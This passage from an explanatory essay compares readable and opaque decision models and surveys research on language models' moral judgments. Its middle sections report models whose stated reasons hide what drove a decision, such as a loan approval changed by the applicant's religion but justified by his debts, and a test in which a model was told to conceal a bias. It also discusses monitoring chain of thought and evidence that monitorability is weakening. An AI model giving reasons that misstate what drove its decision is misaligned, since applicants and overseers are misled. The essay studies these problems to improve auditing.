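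R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An ordinary regression with four inputs did only slightly worse. Its inputs were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

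The teams' errors depended much more on the family than on the prediction method. For outcomes such as eviction, the errors were largest for the families that experienced the event, which are the families a housing agency would want to find. The agency would lose almost no accuracy by choosing a readable model over a complex one, but neither predicts eviction well enough to decide on its own who gets help.

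In medicine, opaque models have had a small advantage in accuracy. *Investigating the Duality* describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks, in which opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than decision trees and rule lists. The same review describes a study of public-policy data that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability. That study also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain, which counts against Rudin's argument. If doctors can't make sense of a readable model, their hospital gains nothing by giving up even half a percentage point of accuracy to use it.

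### Newer models for tables

Most of these comparisons used methods that are now old. Newer methods include pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks already trained on a great many tables. They can predict the missing answers in a new, partly filled-in table without further training.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tests one of them, TabICL, against versions that are easier to inspect. Across 55 datasets, the strongest form of TabICL was right 83.33% of the time on average, and the best inspectable version was right 82.87% of the time. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The inspectable version predicts by taking a weighted average of past cases:

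predicted risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

For a loan, y is 1 if a past borrower failed to repay and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1, and past borrowers who resemble the applicant more get larger weights. Suppose three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second failed to repay. The applicant's predicted risk is then 0.3, and a loan officer can pull out the three files and check whether the borrowers are really comparable. But the network calculates resemblance from 512 numbers it produces for each case, which the officer can't read, so the model gives up a little accuracy and is still only partly readable.

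Researchers are still proposing new designs of this general kind. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (October 2026) uses local linear models, which are simple weighted sums that each apply to a limited range of cases.

Averages over many datasets can hide large differences. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. On five of them, the better of two simple readable models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, came within about 0.04 of the best opaque model. It trailed by 0.10 on the sixth and by 0.19 on the seventh, where it scored 0.448 against 0.638. The paper's own design, a neural network built to be readable, scored 0.634 on the seventh, so nearly all of the gap there came from using too simple a readable model. On the sixth, that network still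 trailed the best opaque model by 0.06.

A buyer should therefore ask which readable models a vendor tried. A vendor that tuned a black box for months but tried only a quick logistic regression has shown very little about how much accuracy a readable model gives up. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen readable models on 216 datasets. The two types that usually did best at predicting a quantity were symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and a modern form of additive model. In the same comparison, models designed to be as short as possible took much longer to train.

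### Images, speech and free text

The results differ when the input is a photograph, a recording or a document. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in image recognition, and people also rely on large networks for speech and free text.

A short formula can often do well on a table because people have already reduced the raw records to a few facts, and the model only has to combine them. Somebody produced the entry "three prior offenses" in Hale's record by reading his police and court files, deciding which events counted, and adding them up.

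Nobody has built a fully readable model that classifies photographs as accurately as a neural network. A single pixel carries almost no information about whether a picture shows a dog, and if the dog moves slightly to the left, most of the pixels change but the right answer doesn't. A model has to combine pixels into edges, edges into shapes, and shapes into something like an ear. Networks learn these intermediate steps from data, which makes them accurate but hard to read. A rule list limited to five pixels would be easy to follow but nearly always wrong. Rudin's sparrow network keeps its accuracy, but only part of it is readable.

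Text has the same problem. "Ann lent Ben $600" and "Ben lent Ann $600" contain the same words, so a readable model that gives each word a number of points must give both sentences the same score. A benefits agency needs to tell them apart, because a loan from Ben may explain a payment into Ann's account. A rule written for this pair of sentences wouldn't cover the thousands of other ways people describe loans, many of which don't use the word "lend" or "loan".

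No short formula could replace the agent that read Joan Pruitt's bank statement and the manual to decide her claim. The agency could still pay an official to read the documents and fill in a table, then apply a readable rule to the table. The main drawback would be the staff time this takes, and the decision's accuracy would depend on how well the official read the file.

### One percentage point

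Even a small loss of accuracy affects many people when a system makes many decisions. Losing one percentage point of accuracy over 100,000 decisions means 1,000 more mistakes. But people can correct some mistakes, which may be easier if they can check the rule behind the decision.

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and can choose between an opaque model that is 85% accurate and a readable one that is 84% accurate. Half of each model's mistakes are wrongful refusals. Claimants who can't see the rule get 5% of these corrected, because an obvious error sometimes turns up anyway. Those who can check the rule against their own records get 20% corrected.

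| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes at first | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| Wrongful refusals among them | 7,500 | 8,000 |
| Refusals corrected | 375 | 1,600 |
| Mistakes that remain | 14,625 | 14,400 |

The less accurate model ends the year with 225 fewer mistakes, but this result depends on the invented correction rates. If claimants got only 10% of the wrongful refusals corrected under the readable model, 15,200 mistakes would remain and the opaque model would be better. At about 17%, both models would leave the same number of mistakes. An agency could find its own rates by trying both models on a random share of claims and following the appeals. The benchmarks can't supply these rates because they score a model on finished records and don't track what happens afterward.

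The table also leaves out faults that people notice before the system goes into use. If a caseworker reads the rule and sees that it counts loans as income, the agency can fix every affected claim at once. Fixing a fault that affects 2% of claims would prevent 2,000 wrong decisions. But the British liver score shows that people can look at a published rule for years without recognizing what it does.

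A patient who dies because a hospital's model ranked her too low can't appeal, so for irreversible decisions like this, readability helps only if it lets people find faults in advance. A hospital with strong evidence that an opaque model would save more lives would need a very good reason to refuse it. But in many of the comparisons on tabular data, the accuracy gap is well below one point or too small to distinguish from chance, and a hospital that chose the opaque model in those cases would give up readability for very little.

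### When there is no answer key

In all these comparisons, a model's predictions are checked against what later happened, such as whether a person was charged again or a borrower repaid. No later event will show whether a kidney should have gone to a young man or to an older mother of three, so researchers who test a model's moral judgments usually count it as right when it agrees with most of the people they asked.

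Studies of kidney allocation show how much a readable model can leave out. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) asks people to choose between two imaginary patients who differ in age, drinking and number of young dependents. It points out that earlier work assumed strict preferences, meaning that everyone favors one patient or the other. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tests language models on such choices, notes that people often disagree and hesitate over them, even in controlled experiments.

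A survey that forces people to answer can turn this hesitation into a false majority. Suppose 40 people out of 100 would give the kidney to the younger patient, 30 would give it to the older one, and 30 can't decide. If everyone must choose and the undecided split evenly, the younger patient wins by 55 to 45. A model that picks the younger patient counts as correct, although 60 of the 100 people did not prefer that choice.

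Simple preference models can also misrepresent people's moral views. They typically give each fact about a patient a number of points, adjusted so that the totals match people's choices as closely as possible. If one person counts heavy drinking against a patient and another thinks the hospital should ignore it, a single model fitted to both may count drinking a little, which neither of them would accept. The model also can't represent someone who considers drinking only when the patients are otherwise alike, unless the modeler has allowed for that possibility. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examines such differences through interviews with members of the public about how kidneys ought to be allocated. It found diverse moral perspectives among people who differed in age, politics and experience of kidney disease.

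A points model of this kind would be perfectly readable. Its simplicity might cause some of its disagreements with the people surveyed, but others would arise because those people disagreed with one another, and no model, however complex, can match them all. Counting every disagreement as accuracy lost to readability would therefore overstate the loss.

### The same verdict for different reasons

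Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested whether language models that reach the same moral verdicts as people also give the same reasons. Three people and seven language models judged 500 short scenarios selected from the existing ETHICS collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the verdict of the majority of the three people on 88.3% to 88.9% of the scenarios. Stronger models have since replaced these three.

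Overall scores can hide large differences between types of question. One smaller model, Gemma 12B, matched people on 91% of questions about everyday wrongdoing but on only 50.5% of questions about which of two situations was better for people's welfare, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

The leading models' scores are also hard to interpret because the people agreed with one another only 88.1% of the time. If every scenario had three usable answers, the people split two to one on roughly 90 of the 500. A leading model disagreed with the majority on fewer than 60. It might have sided with the minority in most of those, which isn't obviously a mistake. In others it disagreed with all three people. For example, all three thought it reasonable for a seller to expect a customer who bought a nice truck to recommend him, but the three leading models classified it as unreasonable.

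When people or models judged an everyday action wrong, they also chose the reasons from a list of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The researchers measured how far two sets of reasons overlapped:

overlap = principles chosen by both ÷ principles chosen by either

If a woman picks harm and respect, and a model picks harm and promise-keeping, they share one of the three principles they picked between them, so the overlap is 0.33. Across all seven models, the average overlap between people and models was 0.35, compared with 0.42 among people.

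The gap between 0.35 and 0.42 is modest, since people who agree that something is wrong often disagree about why. The overlap among the three leading models was much higher, at 0.69. An agency that ran a hard case through all three might take their agreement as strong support, although three people would probably raise a wider range of considerations.

People and models differed most clearly on whether an excuse released somebody from a duty. In one scenario, a driver says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all such scenarios, people most often chose "irrelevant", at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

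This difference could matter in a benefits office. An official deciding whether a transfer counts as income has to ignore anything in the file that looks bad but is irrelevant to the rule. A model that responds to whatever looks bad might agree with the official on most claims but misjudge one from a woman with an old theft conviction. Machidon and colleagues didn't test this. Their judges were five people from a broadly Central European background working on hand-picked scenarios. The researchers also warn that the reasons a model selects may not be what produced its verdict.

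## Whether an AI agent's stated reasons are its real ones

Unlike earlier complex systems, a language-model agent seems to explain itself. LIME and SHAP describe a model from the outside, but an agent's chain of thought comes from the same system that makes the decision and is written in ordinary sentences. Joan Pruitt can understand the sentence about "regular support" in her log without a statistician. If she could rely on the chain of thought, her agency could have the flexibility of a large model and much of the benefit of a readable one.

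Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), as a way to make the model interpretable. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which criticizes this practice, found it in 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it sampled and in 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. The practice is justified only if the text is faithful to the model's actual reasoning, which researchers can test without looking inside the model.

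### Changing one fact in the file

The usual test is to change one fact in a case file, run the agent on both versions, and read the reasons it gives. Pruitt's agency could make two copies of her file, one saying she volunteers at a mosque and the other at a church. If the agent approves one and refuses the other, and both logs discuss only her brother's transfers, a factor missing from the logs may have decided the case.

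It may also have been luck, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. The agency therefore needs many pairs of files. Suppose it runs 1,000 pairs and the two decisions differ in 100 of them. If the difference were only luck, each version would win about 50 times. If the mosque version wins 70 times and the church version 30, a standard calculation called McNemar's test gives

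(70 − 30)² ÷ (70 + 30) = 16.

Luck alone produces a result above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a result of 16 far less often. The mosque version has 40 more approvals per 1,000 files, or four percentage points. But an agency that tests 100 different facts should expect about five results above 3.84 even if none of the facts matters, so it needs a stricter cut-off of about 12. A 60 to 40 split, which gives a result of 4, would no longer count.

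Early tests added a hint to a question instead of changing a fact. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a version that the AI company Anthropic used. The researchers gave a model a question too hard for it, along with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. If the model answered correctly, it had presumably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

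In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without acknowledging the bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Both summaries come from Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have found similar behavior without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both and argued plausibly each time. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), most models that reached opposite conclusions on the same question wrote very similar reasoning both times and changed only the final attribution. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed with its answer. Reasoning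 can also be incomplete without being false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a model gave no false reason for its action, but nobody could have predicted the action from what it wrote.

### Hiring, loans and admissions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole test, including the choice of which facts to change. They asked seven models to accept or reject each of 1,336 applications for software jobs, 2,500 for loans and 1,500 for university places. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which their developers have since replaced.

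First, a language model reads 30 of the applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes facts that might matter, such as an applicant's sex or how formally she writes. For each fact, it writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it, and these instructions produce the pairs. Another model then discards facts whose pairs also differ in some other way. This step removed 42% of the candidate facts.

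The program then runs the model under test on a small batch of pairs and doubles the batch at each stage. It applies McNemar's test with a cut-off that gets stricter as the number of facts rises, and it drops facts early if they have almost no chance of passing. It also checks the reasoning in every pair where the decision changed, and drops a fact if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of those responses. The remaining facts changed the model's decisions, but the model mostly did not cite them as reasons.

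| Task | Applicants the models favored | Models affected (of 7) | Extra approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | People with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
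| Loans | People with better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection it treated his debts as too high for his income, and in the approval it wrote that his good credit outweighed the same debts. Across all the pairs in which religion changed the decision, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

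The rejected man could check his debts and his income, find both correct, and never learn that a different sentence about his faith would have got him the loan. As with Sam's credit score, he could find this out only by comparing his file with others.

The effects are small for any one applicant, though they add up over many decisions. They are also less certain individually than they appear in the table, since about a third of the effects Arcuschin and colleagues detected have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Their consistent direction is stronger evidence, because every effect of sex favored women and every effect of race or ethnicity favored minorities, in models from several companies. The researchers warn that other features of the applications could partly explain the direction, and all the hiring files were for the same kind of job.

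To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to favor or penalize certain applicants without admitting it. The program caught 85% of these hidden biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the program correctly dropped every case.

The 30% rule leaves a gap, because the program counts an applicant's ethnicity as cited even if the model writes that it is "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote remarks of this kind. It mentioned one race-related fact in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan cases it described such facts as irrelevant. These remarks make Grok look more open than the others, and an auditor can at least learn from them what to test. But they may be false, and only the paired files can show whether ethnicity affected the decision.

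### What models said about immigrants, and whom they chose

Another way to test a model's stated reasons is to ask what it cares about and compare its answer with its choices. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, did this with two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. They showed each model 10,000 pairs of imaginary immigrants who differed in nine respects, including job, education, country and sex, and asked which of the two the United States should admit. In separate interviews, they asked the models to rank the nine factors and explain the ranking.

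GPT-3.5 replied that "gender should not influence immigration decisions." Its choices favored women anyway, and GPT-4's favored them more. Mao and Zhao fitted a formula to GPT-4's choices in which being male has a weight of −0.52. If a man and a woman are alike in everything else, the chance that GPT-4 picks the man is

1 ÷ (1 + e^0.52) ≈ 0.37.

It therefore picks the woman about 63% of the time, and the difference between the two rates is the 25.5 points that Mao and Zhao report. The gap was 16.8 points for GPT-3.5 and, by the same calculation, about 6.5 points for participants in the original experiment.

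The interviews could also make a model look worse than its choices did. GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny", but when it had to choose, it was slightly more likely to admit an Iraqi than an otherwise identical Indian. An auditor who had read only the interviews would have looked for discrimination against Iraqis and missed the discrimination against men.

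The models described themselves fairly well on the biggest factors. They stressed employment plans, which affected their choices most. GPT-4 criticized people who had once entered the country illegally, and it almost never picked them. The models made each choice in one word and gave their reasons in a different conversation, so this experiment doesn't test a chain of thought. It does show that a vendor can't establish what an agent values by asking it.

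### High principles and ordinary choices

Stated reasons are harder to check in a moral dilemma, where there may be no hidden fact to find. Researchers can still check whether the choice fits the justification. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. They posed each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected more than 600 responses.

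The researchers classified the models' responses with a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At Stages 1 and 2, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At Stages 3 and 4, they reason about what others expect and what the rules require, and at Stages 5 and 6, about abstract principles such as universal rights. About half of human answers fall in Stage 4 and only about a fifth in the top two stages, but 86% of the models' responses fell in the top two. Even an 8-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, averaged 5.17 on the scale.

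Most models made choices that fitted their stated reasons. Cramér's V was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But some models repeatedly gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that suited Stage 3 or 4. For example, a model might write that a human life outweighs any property right and then advise Heinz to obey the law. The mismatch was largest in three mid-sized models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and smallest in two large models trained to reason at length.

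Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them. The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The scoring was done by language models with similar training, which may have given high scores to phrases the tested models had learned to use. Three scoring models gave similar averages, but they could share a bias, and the researchers recommend comparing the scores with human ones in future work.

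The mismatch also depends on assigning a stage to a choice, but Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices, because someone can defend either stealing the drug or refusing to steal it at any stage. The researchers also overinterpret the models' similar scores across the six dilemmas, because two answers can both belong to Stage 5 and rest on quite different considerations.

### The same dilemma in different words

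Language models sometimes contradict themselves by both approving of and opposing the same course of action. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports experiments in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several models and to hundreds of Americans. The models leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People's answers were much steadier. The researchers' preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception among the models.

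Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, worked out how to separate a model's view from its habits of answering. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether it approves of withdrawing a patient's treatment, and it answers "yes" 20% of the time. She then asks whether it opposes withdrawal, and it answers "no" 90% of the time. Both of those answers favor withdrawal, so

pull of the word = 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7

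view of withdrawal = 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1.

Both results can range from −1 to 1. This model is nearly undecided about withdrawal but strongly biased toward the word "no". A doctor who asked only the first question would conclude that the model was firmly against withdrawal, and any reasons it gave would seem to confirm this.

Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models and 20 dilemmas and found at least one such bias in every model. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average pull of 0.70 toward "no" and a further 0.21 toward whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no pull toward either word, so it would have passed a simple check with reversed questions. But it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B. Letting models reason first changed these biases but did not reliably remove them, although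 Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting.

The models did have fairly stable underlying views. Huang measured these both by asking the models for ratings on a scale and by having another model classify their free-form answers. The results of the two methods agreed well, with a median correlation of 0.87. A hospital can therefore find out how an agent leans, but not from a single yes-or-no question.

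The way a dispute is told can also change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as asking again without any edits. Retelling the same dispute from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

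In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic", and another model called him judgmental. His new confidence might be a fair reason to think less of him, but both criticisms were about how he had treated his girlfriend, which was the same in both versions.

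Changing the form of the instructions changed verdicts about as often as changing the point of view did. When the models had to explain before giving a verdict instead of afterward, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%, so much of the effect of explaining first may have nothing to do with reasoning.

Models trained to reason at length were not clearly steadier. When they rechecked their conclusions under every form of instruction, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. The rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since different models tended to recheck the same disputes, which were presumably the difficult ones. Pruitt's agency could therefore use its logs, even if they aren't faithful, to find cases in which the agent keeps reconsidering and send them to an official.

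Text unrelated to a dilemma can also affect what a model chooses. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) put unrelated passages before moral questions and found that, in some cases, unpleasant passages made models less likely to choose the helpful action. An agent that reads long files will often encounter such material. For example, an asylum interview may describe torture a few lines before the date that the decision depends on.

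### Why the reasons and the decision can differ

Part of the explanation is how developers train these models. People or other models rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more common. The raters see only the text. If one loan refusal cites the applicant's religion and another cites her debts, they will prefer the second, so the model learns to write about debts. Training does much less to stop religion from affecting the decision, because a rater who sees one file at a time can't tell that a similar applicant of another religion would have got a different decision.

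Kasat and colleagues similarly argue that models learn to mention human rights and preventing harm whenever they face a dilemma, because such answers get good ratings. One model trained mainly for programming used noticeably fewer moral terms, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. Cheung and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence that training can create biases. They found the preference for "no" in the version of a Llama model tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version trained only to predict text.

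Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, with a related model that wasn't. The two models had the same number of unmentioned biases on loan applications, though not the same ones.

A model can also act on a reason without writing it down. It produces text one word or piece of a word at a time, and each piece takes a full pass through the network, with billions of calculations. A single pass can be enough to settle an easy question. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict a model's action from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to change the choice, the text often justified the new one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise concludes that much of the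 written reasoning may not directly influence the decision.

A model can give a reason that isn't its real one without intending to deceive, just as the shoppers who explained their choice between identical stockings weren't lying. But it can still leave Pruitt with a reason that would be useless in an appeal.

### When the model has to write the steps down

The low rates of mention in the early tests are less surprising if a model can act on a hint without writing about it. METR's researchers argue that those hints were too easy, because a model can take in "the answer is A" in a single pass and gains nothing by discussing it. So they wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and gave them to three models, along with math problems that the models couldn't solve unaided.

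In one of the harder clues, two colleagues email about a puzzle in which a donkey eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight. The answer to the math problem is four more than the pasta's original length, so to use the clue, a model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add four to get 15. The researchers first measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything, so they knew when it needed to write out its reasoning.

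The researchers then examined 21,272 runs in which the models used clues they couldn't have solved without writing out their steps. In only three runs, the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been errors in the data. The models didn't always admit using a clue, but they almost always wrote down their working, which is often what an investigator needs.

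METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the answer had come from a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The researchers had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made the models more open about using them. However, prompts designed to make them less open had only a modest effect.

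This is good evidence that the text is useful for catching complicated misbehavior, such as a plan to sabotage a program in several steps. It is much weaker evidence that the text would reveal the biases in loans and hiring. An agent can notice that an applicant is called Miguel or writes formally without reasoning in writing, so these facts resemble the easy clues. Their influence is also harder to detect from the text. A correct answer to a very hard math problem looks suspicious if the working is missing, but a loan refusal that cites high debts looks normal even if the applicant's name influenced it.

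Jia and Mu tested more directly whether the text affects the answer. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, replaced one step of its written reasoning with a false one, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, the false step had not changed the outcome. Gemma 2, a small model, reached a wrong answer from the false step only 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic, compared with 22.3% on general-knowledge exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems.

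The last figure is probably too high, since human checkers disagreed with many of the labels behind it, but the trend also appears in the exam questions alone. The model followed false steps in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in its weakest subject, a collection of facts about the world. Jia and Mu tested only small models, and one trained to reason at length followed far fewer false steps. The risk they point out is still practical for agents, which often take a step from a document they have found. If the search returns an outdated paragraph of the benefits manual, the agent may follow it on the claims that are hardest to check.

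The reasoning a model writes can influence its decision and still be an incomplete account of it. In the loan example, the model's remark that the man's debts were too high may well have led to the rejection, but the sentence about his religion may have led the model to make that remark. Changing the remark would show that it mattered, but only changing the file would show whether the sentence about religion had prompted it.

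Pruitt's log is therefore reliable about the sum but much less reliable about why the agent treated the transfers as support. A model can make that judgment in a single pass, and the sentence it writes afterward would sound just as reasonable if something else in her file had determined the judgment. Many moral judgments are probably like this. The models in Huang's experiments gave verdicts on assisted dying with their extended reasoning switched off, so they evidently didn't need to write out that reasoning to reach a verdict.

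METR's reassuring result also depends on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there may be fewer such tasks for a more capable model. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily people can catch an agent doing something undesirable. The study found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

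## Whether a language model's internal workings can be read

If nobody can rely on the reasons an agent writes, an investigator could try to read the model's internal calculations instead. Whoever runs a language model can record its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and interpretability researchers try to translate these into terms people can use. If they succeeded, an expert could check whether the agent that refused Joan Pruitt had ever treated her brother's transfers as possible loans, regardless of what it wrote in its log.

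The need to read models' internal workings is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

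### Why the numbers are hard to read

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers and keeps 8,192 numbers for each piece. If Pruitt's file and the manual came to 5,000 pieces, the model would produce more than three billion of these numbers in reading them once. The judgment about her brother's money would probably depend on a great many of them.

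Researchers once hoped that each unit in a neural network would stand for one thing. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes the best-known counterexample, a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network must represent more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several units, and the patterns overlap.

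Suppose a network has only two numbers to record whether a file mentions a loan, a gift or wages. It can store a loan as (1, 0), a gift as (−0.5, 0.87) and wages as (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs point 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the two results.

| The file mentions | Stored numbers | Loan reading | Gift reading | Wages reading |
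|---|---|---|---|---|
| a loan | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a gift | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| wages | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| a loan and a gift | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network ignores negative readings, it gets the right answer whenever the file mentions only a loan, only a gift or only wages. If the file mentions both a loan and a gift, their readings fall by half. If it mentions all three, the patterns cancel out, and the stored numbers are the same as for a file that mentions none of them. The second number rises for gifts, falls for wages and stays at zero for loans, so on its own it doesn't match any concept that people have a word for.

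This kind of storage works because most concepts are absent from most texts. A network with thousands of numbers instead of two can store many more concepts than it has numbers, with only slight interference between them. But a reader has to find the directions that represent concepts before they can interpret the numbers.

### Finding a concept and changing it

A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. It can detect a concept even when that concept has no effect on the model's decisions. The small court network described earlier scored defendants on a missed court date, a pending charge and being under 23, using two hidden units, A and B. A probe that guesses "under 23" whenever 2A + 5B is above 8 would be right for seven of the eight possible combinations of these factors. The activations contain information about age, but being under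 23 never changes whom the network holds.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, likewise warns that a probe can recover information that a language model encodes but doesn't use. Pruitt's agent reads her first name, so a probe might well detect her sex from its activations even if her sex didn't affect the refusal.

Researchers test whether information inside a model affects its output by changing the activations and watching what the model produces. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but they found an activation pattern for it partway through the calculation. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test,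 they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, but an edit can also mislead. In the court network, a 19-year-old defendant with a missed date and a pending charge has A = 2 and B = 1, so his score is 5 and the court holds him. If an expert sets B to zero, his score falls to 4 and the court releases him. Since B increases with youth, the edit wrongly suggests that the court held him partly for being young. A 30-year-old man with the same record scores 6, and the court holds him as well. The edit misleads because no real defendant produces A = 2 together with B = 0.

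An edit that doesn't change a model's behavior is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently the network had the same information in another form. If an expert removed a pattern for Pruitt's religion and the agent still refused her, her religion could have affected the decision through another pattern the expert had missed.

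### Splitting activations into features

Probes and edits of this kind start from a concept that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without being told what to find. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Here, h is the list of activations, each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the f's at zero. In the example with two numbers, a successful autoencoder would learn the three directions and represent (0.5, 0.87) as a loan plus a gift.

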